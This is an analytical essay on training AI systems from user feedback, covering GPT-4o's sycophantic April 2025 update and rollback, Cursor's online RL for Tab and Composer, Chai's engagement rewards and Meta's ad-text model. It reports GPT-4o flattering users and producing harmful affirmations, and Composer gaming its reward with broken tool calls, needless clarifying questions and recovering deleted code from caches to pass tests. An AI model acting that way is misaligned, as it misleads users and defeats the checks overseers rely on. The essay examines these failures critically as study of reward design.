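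OpenAI published two explanations, a short one on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Most of the other evidence comes from newspaper interviews with people who worked on ChatGPT, many of them anonymous.

### Millions of side-by-side choices

OpenAI was training on user feedback well before April 2025. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, described the method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two answers to the same request and recorded which one the user preferred. OpenAI then used these choices to train GPT-4o, a method staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". According to one person who worked on GPT-4o, the company trained a reward model on the choices and then maximised that model's score.

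People involved told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one of them in LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors liked it far more than staff had expected. ChatGPT's daily use also rose, an increase one person called a "wow" bump.

LM Arena asks visitors to choose between responses, almost exactly as ChatGPT had asked its users to do, so a win there mainly confirmed that the model had learned what people pick. The model may also have become better at everyday tasks such as drafting an email, which science tests don't measure. Some staff warned that overusing this kind of user feedback could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using it in later updates.

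### Choosing between candidates

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated it. The April update included changes to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own.

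*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the company chose the version to release. Engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, and a version known internally as HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate of return had become one of the product team's main measures.

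HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the check. One member told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI also says that some expert testers found that the model "felt" slightly off.

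The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and OpenAI also says that staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. These statements could all be true if nobody carried the discussion over into the formal test results. The difference affects how we judge the decision, since overruling a vague concern is easier to excuse than overruling a specific one.

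OpenAI's release process did not include a sycophancy evaluation, even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had built such an evaluation in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

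The people deciding on the launch therefore had good offline scores, a favorable A/B test and some uneasy testers. They released HH, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Overruling a few testers can be reasonable, since any change of personality will bother someone. But the complaint here was that HH tried too hard to please users, and evidence that users liked it didn't address that concern.

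### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The company had expected users to barely notice the update, so it did not announce it in advance and published few details. According to The Decoder, chief executive Sam Altman said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively.

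Users soon posted examples. In one, a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious case, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation), which reduced much of the problem without retraining. On Monday they began replacing HH with the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each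 week.

The withdrawal doesn't show that the A/B test was wrong about what the average user liked. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a small minority, and the typical user may still have preferred HH. OpenAI has not published approval rates from that weekend.

### Comparing the explanations

In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, it published a more technical account, which it called an early assessment. This said that the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs reward had probably amplified the shift.

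Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The article doesn't say who provided this information.

The two explanations are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose that the primary reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.10 points, and that each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.04 points. With a penalty weight of β = 0.02 and a model that initially flatters in 20% of its answers, the formula for the optimum of training gives these results:

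| Changes included | Reward gap in favour of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0.2% |
| Any one | −0.06 | 1.2% |
| Any two | −0.02 | 8% |
| All three | +0.02 | 40% |

Staff who tested each change separately would find flattery in 1.2% of answers, well below the original 20%, and would probably approve all three. The combined model would flatter in 40% of its answers. If engineers then removed only the thumbs reward, flattery would drop to 8%, and they could reasonably blame that reward. Removing either of the other two changes instead would have had the same effect.

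The figures are invented, and the effects of real changes would differ and wouldn't simply add up. Memory and fresher data aren't reward signals, though they could still affect which answers get the highest reward. OpenAI would have to run ablations to find out what happened in HH, retraining the model with one change left out each time. It has published no ablations, and it hasn't said what the primary reward signal was, how much weight the thumbs ratings had, how large the A/B test was, or how often HH and its predecessor flattered users.

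OpenAI's two statements also don't mention training on the side-by-side choices. The longer one lists such comparisons only among the things OpenAI measures in A/B tests. If the Journal's sources are right, user approval was shaping GPT-4o long before OpenAI added the thumbs reward, which would help explain why removing HH didn't solve the problem.

### The version that came back

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. That was probably true compared with HH. But Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. eWeek also traces the complaints about flattery to the March update.

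Other signs had come in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. According to a later Wall Street Journal report, carried by To Vima, the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users found the new model cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In its notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) says that some of these subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas off the model, and that they preferred its warmth.

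OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though customers on business, enterprise and education plans could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, while To Vima says it could be hundreds of thousands. The share doesn't reliably show how many people wanted the model, because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a submenu for every new chat.

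People briefed on the decision gave the Journal a further reason. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

### The people who wanted to keep it

More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025. He credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI companion had made her more confident and comfortable.

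The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a Syracuse University researcher analysed posts from the campaign to keep the model and found clear emotional attachment in only about 27% of them. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills.

These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, even though flattery can also earn approval. Estrella describes changes in his life, which is much stronger evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up right after an answer. Nobody can say whether a less agreeable model would have helped him just as much that night. The same uncertainty applies when people say GPT-4o harmed them.

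### The lawsuits

In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns. At least one user had killed someone else. By June there were at least 18 related suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Complaints filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event in May 2024.

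The mother of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025 aged 24, alleges that ChatGPT validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts and encouraged her to keep talking to it instead of to the people around her. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* describes another suit, in which a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. OpenAI has called the deaths and breakdowns heartbreaking and says it keeps improving how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. It also says nobody yet knows how far AI causes such crises, or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

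The lawsuits don't directly test whether the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused harm. The withdrawn update was in use for less than a week, while the Carrier complaint covers 18 months. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most widely used chatbot for more than a year, so it could account for most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than its competitors.

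### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two statements, OpenAI promised changes to its training, testing and communication. The best evidence that it followed through is in its system cards, the safety testing reports it publishes with major models. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the sycophancy results from the GPT-5 card of August 2025. On a fixed set of test messages, the new main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

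OpenAI was therefore measuring sycophancy both offline and in live use within four months of the rollback. These are its own preliminary measurements, and they compare GPT-5 with that summer's version of GPT-4o, not with HH. We also can't tell from a fall of 69% how common sycophancy was before or after.

OpenAI later extended its testing to related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced by 65–80% the responses that fell short of its standard. The GPT-5.1 system card says that pre-release safety reviews now include tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Smaller updates don't get a system card, but OpenAI lists many of them in its *Model Release Notes*.

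| What OpenAI promised | What it has shown since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | The GPT-5 card gives offline and live results |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | The safety review covers emotional reliance, but OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 mention no launch stopped because of sycophancy |
| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight | OpenAI says it kept user feedback from becoming too powerful in training, but gives no figures |
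| Add an opt-in "alpha" test phase in some cases | The release notes don't mention one |
| Announce small updates and list known limitations | Some entries from June 2025 list limitations, but the short notes on changes of tone in 2026 don't |
| Offer several personalities and more control | Users can choose a base style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm |
| Draw on broader, democratic feedback | The Model Spec revision of September 2025 used public input |

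The promise to block launches matters most because it concerns the decision that went wrong in April. It is also the hardest to check from outside, since the public may never hear about an update that OpenAI stopped because of the model's personality. The lack of a known example is therefore weak evidence that the company broke its promise.

One entry in the release notes shows OpenAI reacting faster after a launch. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. Schedules still influence decisions before a launch. The Journal reports that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, though it doesn't say that they were worried about sycophancy.

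### User signals after the "code red"

According to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and the company spent much of late 2025 trying to regain it without repeating the spring's mistakes. Google's Gemini 3 had taken the lead on LM Arena. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to put ChatGPT ahead of other projects.

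The memo made better model performance the top priority, to be achieved through "better use of user signals". Altman gave topping LM Arena as an example of the goal. The same kind of feedback and the same public test had made GPT-4o look successful in 2024.

The Journal reports that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from them. A spokeswoman said that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing so that it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, takes the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but the published quotations don't support that strong a claim.

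OpenAI's documents from 2026 show that user feedback still affects its models, but they don't show how. In January, the company reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. It did this by changing a setting, which required no training on ratings. In its March release notes, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflects user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Staff could have achieved this by using feedback as a reward, or by reading complaints and writing better examples. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) said that the training data includes information from users, which is also too broad a description to show how feedback was used.

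Two weeks after the GPT-5.3 Instant release, OpenAI released another update to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases tempt users to send another message, so a reward for continued conversation would tend to make them more common. But the model could also have learned them from example answers or internet text, and OpenAI didn't say where they came from.

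## Coding assistants: learning from edits that users keep

OpenAI's ratings recorded whether people liked an answer. A programmer has to work with the code she accepts from an assistant, and she will usually change or delete it if it doesn't run. Coding products can record these later changes as well as the initial acceptance, which gives them the strongest case for training on user behaviour. The most detailed public accounts come from Cursor, a code editor whose maker trains two of its models this way. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests by reading files, editing them and running commands.

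### When an autocomplete should stay silent

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. If it shows a suggestion, the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions distract the user, and sometimes no model could predict what the user will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

Cursor's post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) explains the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

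expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is above zero only when p, the probability that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25%. Below that, the model gets a higher reward by suggesting nothing. For any threshold t, a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection gives an expected reward of p − t. Choosing t means deciding how much an interruption bothers the user. At 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones.

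Simpler rewards would lead the model to make too many or too few suggestions. A reward that only counted acceptances would not penalize rejections, so the model would score highest by always suggesting something. Rewarding the acceptance rate would favor showing only suggestions that are nearly certain to be accepted. Suppose that in 100 pauses, the model has ten suggestions with a 90% chance of acceptance and 90 with a 50% chance. Showing the first ten gives a 90% acceptance rate but only nine accepted suggestions, while showing all 100 gives a 54% rate and 54 accepted suggestions. Cursor's formula gives 6.5 points for the first strategy and 29 for the second.

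The simplified reward still favours trivial suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function with a 40% chance gets 0.15. Cursor says its real reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same problem in Copilot. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code.

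After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly that fewer unwanted suggestions interrupted them.

GitHub got a similar result without rewarding acceptance. It trains the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit with rewards from a language model, which grades suggestions against written criteria. Staff use acceptances only to compare versions in A/B tests. The May release showed 19% fewer suggestions with a 23% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions again stayed about the same. A team can therefore make autocomplete less intrusive without training on user acceptances. The two products started from different baselines, so comparing their figures doesn't show which method works better.

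### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward in these sessions depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. The simulation leaves out the person giving the instructions, who is much harder to imitate than a computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor adds training on real users.

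Cursor serves the current version of its model to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions. Software in the editor translates what users do into signals, which Cursor's systems turn into rewards. The training program then calculates and applies changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Cursor runs the new version through its offline evaluations, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. If it doesn't perform significantly worse, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

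This speed keeps the feedback relevant. Rewards collected from an old version reflect that version's mistakes, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on them is more likely to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. Training Tab requires fresh feedback for the same reason, and its cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. But a five-hour cycle allows more than 30 releases a week, and small faults can add up across them, so a team working at this pace also needs to compare new releases against a fixed older version.

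Cursor hasn't published Composer's full reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures the company uses to test changes to the software around its models. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code changes still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. The second comes from a language model that reads the user's next message. If the user moves on to the next feature, that suggests success, and if she pastes in an error report, the code probably failed.

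Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. Its post doesn't give the size of the test, the starting rates or the margins of error. The training presumably rewarded something close to the first two measures, so these gains mainly confirm that the training worked, as the extra hearts did at Meta, although an edit that stays in the code is better evidence of usefulness than a heart.

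### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer found two ways to avoid being marked down, both of which relied on gaps in the reward.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer began to send broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a broken call never led to a negative reward. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure costs 1, and that the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task:

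| What the agent does | Score under the original rule | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | −0.6 on average | −0.6 on average |
| Sends a broken tool call | None, because Cursor discards the example | −1 |

Discarded examples earn neither a reward nor a penalty, but broken calls still became more common, probably because the probabilities of everything the model might write add up to 1. Each penalty for an honest failure makes that attempt less likely and everything else slightly more likely, including the broken call, which is never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. With the scores in the table, an honest attempt then has a higher expected reward than a broken call whenever it has any chance of success.

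The second gap was harder to close. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalised it for asking too many questions. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if staff hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

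The post doesn't say what Cursor changed. One option is to penalize questions. With the scores above, an edit scores 2p − 1 on average, where p is its chance of success. If questions carry no penalty, the agent should ask whenever p is below 50%. With a penalty of 0.4, it should ask only when p is below 30%. Too large a penalty would teach it to guess at ambiguous requests, so a team also has to test whether the agent edits when it shouldn't. Cursor tests for this with questions to which the agent should respond without editing any code.

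The share of edits that users keep can hide an agent's avoidance of risky requests. Suppose that users make 80 easy requests, where they keep 90% of the edits, and 20 risky ones, where they keep 40%. They keep 80 edits out of 100. If the agent asks questions instead of attempting half of the risky requests, they keep 76 out of 90. The rate rises from 80% to 84%, but users get four fewer useful edits. The team therefore also needs to track how often the agent attempts an edit.

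A reward of zero for doing nothing was central to Tab's design, but Composer had one by accident, which taught its agent to avoid difficult work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier with live users but harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object, and each attempt then becomes a bug report. That is a fair point about faults that get in the user's way, such as broken calls and needless questions, but it doesn't apply to faults that users can't see. The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want".

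Rewards that don't come from users can also mislead. GitHub found that an early version of its completion model padded its suggestions with code comments because training had favoured longer completions, so it added a penalty for unnecessary comments. To train a later version of its Composer model, Cursor deleted features from working codebases and rewarded the model when its replacement code passed the original tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model sometimes recovered the missing information instead of working it out. Monitoring tools caught it finding a deleted function's signature in a leftover cache file in one case, and decompiling Java bytecode into readable code to reconstruct an interface in another.

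### What a kept edit leaves out

The employee with the home-office question had to judge the answer by how it sounded, but a programmer can run the code and its tests within minutes. If she keeps a bad edit, she usually has to deal with the problems herself. Her decision to keep an edit is therefore a little like a response to a delayed survey that every user answers.

Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but many problems take much longer to appear. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked about 649,000 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. Half of the lines that were later modified had lasted at least 40 days. Only 36% of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes, and about as many were improvements or new features. Survival is therefore an imperfect measure of quality, because people may delete good code or leave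 bad code in place without looking at it again.

Security flaws are especially likely to survive, because the code works normally until someone attacks it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) by five AI assistants in 6,299 public projects, using automated scanners to check for known faults before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't break it, and the assistants removed slightly more of these than they added. But the assistants introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

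In a Microsoft project, Copilot inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker run their own commands. The code stayed in the project for several weeks. In another case, the agent Devin used a variable it had never defined, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. A reward based on checking the code after an hour, or even a month, would have counted both edits as kept.

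Of the problems the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. In a sample they checked by hand, about one in seven flagged problems was a false alarm. The study didn't compare assistants with human programmers, so it isn't evidence that assistants write worse code than people do. For a team choosing a reward, it matters more that developers accepted faulty code and often left it in place.

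Maintenance problems build up in a similar way. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-scanning tools rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers' models suggest that the added complexity later slowed the projects down.

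Those projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, before either of the training programmes described above became public, so the results don't show what rewarding kept edits does to code. The researchers also identified adopters from configuration files and couldn't tell how much each project used the tool. The study does show that a team can keep adding code that makes its later work harder, which can happen even when no single edit looks bad enough to reject.

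Other evidence is more favourable to the assistants. *Will It Survive?* found that when each accepted contribution counted equally, lines written by agents were about 17% less likely to be modified at any given time than lines written by people in the same projects. The difference was not statistically significant when each line counted equally, which let a few huge contributions dominate. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that files written by AI received about half as many commits in their first month as files written by people, and concluded that AI-written files impose no severe immediate burden.

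A company's keep rate can depend heavily on whether it counts lines or contributions. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 contributions, one of which adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. In this example, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the contributions. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the team tried 88 combinations of such measurement choices. For Devin, the choices determined whether its code appeared to need changing sooner than human code. For agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, they changed the size of the difference but not its direction. The paper also shows that Xia and Miller's earlier finding of about 49% more corrective maintenance on agents' code depends on how researchers classify the reason for a change.

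A kept edit is also weaker evidence of quality if the user never read it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers trusted AI code too much and accepted it without proper checks. The volume of AI code makes careful reading even harder. In one Anthropic compiler project, Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks.

Cursor expects its agents to work for hours in the background and to get feedback less often. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems right for a user with thorough tests. A user who only checks that the program starts will keep thousands of lines she never judged, and the reward will count them all as approved.

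## Engagement and retention as goals

When a programmer keeps an AI's edit, that is evidence the edit was useful. Most chatbot conversations provide no comparable evidence, so companies look at how much people use the product. Usage data is cheap to collect and covers every user, including the great majority who never rate an answer. But people often use the same name for four different things.

Time spent is how long people use the product, and return visits are how often they come back to it. Stated satisfaction is how satisfied they say they are when asked. Benefit is how much better off they are for having used the product, and logs don't record this.

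Suppose the employee asks about her home office again, and this time the chatbot correctly tells her she can't deduct it. She checks the rule and closes the app after two minutes, annoyed. Another user talks to the chatbot about a break-up from eleven at night until two, then sleeps badly.

| | Employee with the tax question | User who talks until two |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
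| Return visits | Perhaps next tax season | The following night |
| Stated satisfaction | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
| Benefit | She avoids a false claim on her tax return | Some comfort, then a bad day at work |

The late-night conversation scores higher on everything the company can easily measure. Average time spent can also rise when a user leaves. These two users average 91 minutes, but if the employee gives up on the product, the average among those who remain rises to 180. Long conversations aren't always bad, since someone else might spend the same three hours learning statistics.

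### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues describe how the company rewarded engagement directly. They assumed that people who find a bot's replies captivating will talk to it longer and return more often.

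The team started with GPT-J 6B, an open language model, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. For each user message, the model wrote four replies, a small reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The team didn't retrain the chatbot on these scores. Choosing among four replies can make any particular reply at most four times as likely, so the pressure toward high-scoring replies was fairly weak.

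Chai trained three versions of the reward model on a log of 50 million partial conversations. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would keep the reply rather than regenerate it, and the third predicted both. Chai tested each version on new users for thirty days against the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Retention at day 30 |
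|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a reported error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, though it comes from a single test. According to the paper's abstract, a gain of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a rise of over 30% in retention, but in the thirty-day test, the version with that rise lengthened conversations by only 17%.

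These are relative gains. If 10% of users were still active after thirty days without the reward model, a 30% gain would raise that to 13%.

Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, but one that predicted whether it would get four had no clear effect. Conversation length also depends on things other than the content of the replies. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and delaying it by two seconds shortened them by 6%.

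The preprint still has placeholders for some results, so its details call for caution. More importantly, the tests recorded only behaviour and star ratings, so they can't show whether anyone felt less lonely or lost sleep. Irvine and colleagues planned to go further and retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on each new batch of conversations. Meta's team later pursued engagement through repeated releases of its AI characters, but used annotators' preferences as the main reward.

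### Advertising text trained on clicks

Clicks can be a reasonable reward when a click is close to what the customer is paying for. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model, AdLlama, to write ads that more people click on. An advertiser writes an ad, the model suggests variations of the text, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run.

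Meta had records of advertisers testing several texts for the same advertisement, with the same image, title and target audience. The team paired these texts and trained a reward model to prefer the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. Because only the text differed within each pair, the reward model couldn't use the product's popularity or the audience's eagerness to predict which text got the higher rate. Meta's model of heart reactions lacked this protection. The team also trained a reward model on single advertisements and their click-through rates, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. During reinforcement learning, a length penalty kept the advertisements from growing too long.

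For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that only imitated well-written examples. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests they liked its output.

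Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks, not sales, because they say purchases are too rare to be a usable signal. Suppose 2% of the people who click go on to buy. If the new text attracts more casual clickers and that share falls to 1.88%, the extra clicks produce no extra sales.

The study also doesn't report whether people who clicked on the advertisements found the click worthwhile. Advertisers choose to use the tool, but readers' clicks supply the reward, so a click counts as a success even if the reader finds nothing she wants. The paper does acknowledge that a team may need to balance clicks against creativity, the advertiser's instructions on tone and the variety of advertisements people see.

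### Why people stay longer than they want to

Even a company that wants only to make its users happy can go wrong by maximising engagement. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

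Their model, designed for feeds of posts and videos, divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self may continue without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may then keep the user there too long. Only the reflective self's benefit counts as the user's benefit in the model.

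The outcome depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the user still has a use for the product.
- W is what she would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still has a use for more.
- p is the chance that an item pulls her on to the next one regardless.

The average session then has this length and this net benefit:

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

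benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wanted. The second covers the extra items she reads only on impulse, each of which reduces her benefit by W. If her total benefit would be negative, she stays away and both figures are zero.

The formulas can be applied to a chatbot by treating each answer as an item. With invented values and W = 1, they give:

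| Version of the chatbot | v | q | p | Answers per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Useful for more of her questions | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Even harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Harder still | 3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes longer to get to the point | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

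Two of these versions have sessions that last five answers, but one gives the user ten times the benefit of the other. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If the company keeps making the chatbot harder to stop using, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits, which fits the experience of heavy users who one day delete their accounts.

In the last row, the user stays for four answers because the chatbot spreads over several messages what it could have said in one, not because of impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging version differs from the most beneficial one, the engaging version either has a stronger pull or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items.

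They also prove that engagement is a good guide when nothing pulls hard and all items have roughly equal value. If every item has the same value v and p never exceeds some limit α, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

αv / (1 − α)

With v = 3 and α = 0.05, the loss is 0.16, which is small compared with the benefit of 4 in the original version. Questions about tax law probably come close to this case, since few people feel an urge to keep asking them, but companionship and role-play may not.

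Unlike a feed, a chatbot requires the user to write something before she gets the next answer, which gives her a chance to reflect on whether to continue. Teasers at the end of answers, like the ones OpenAI removed from GPT-5.3 Instant, weaken that protection.

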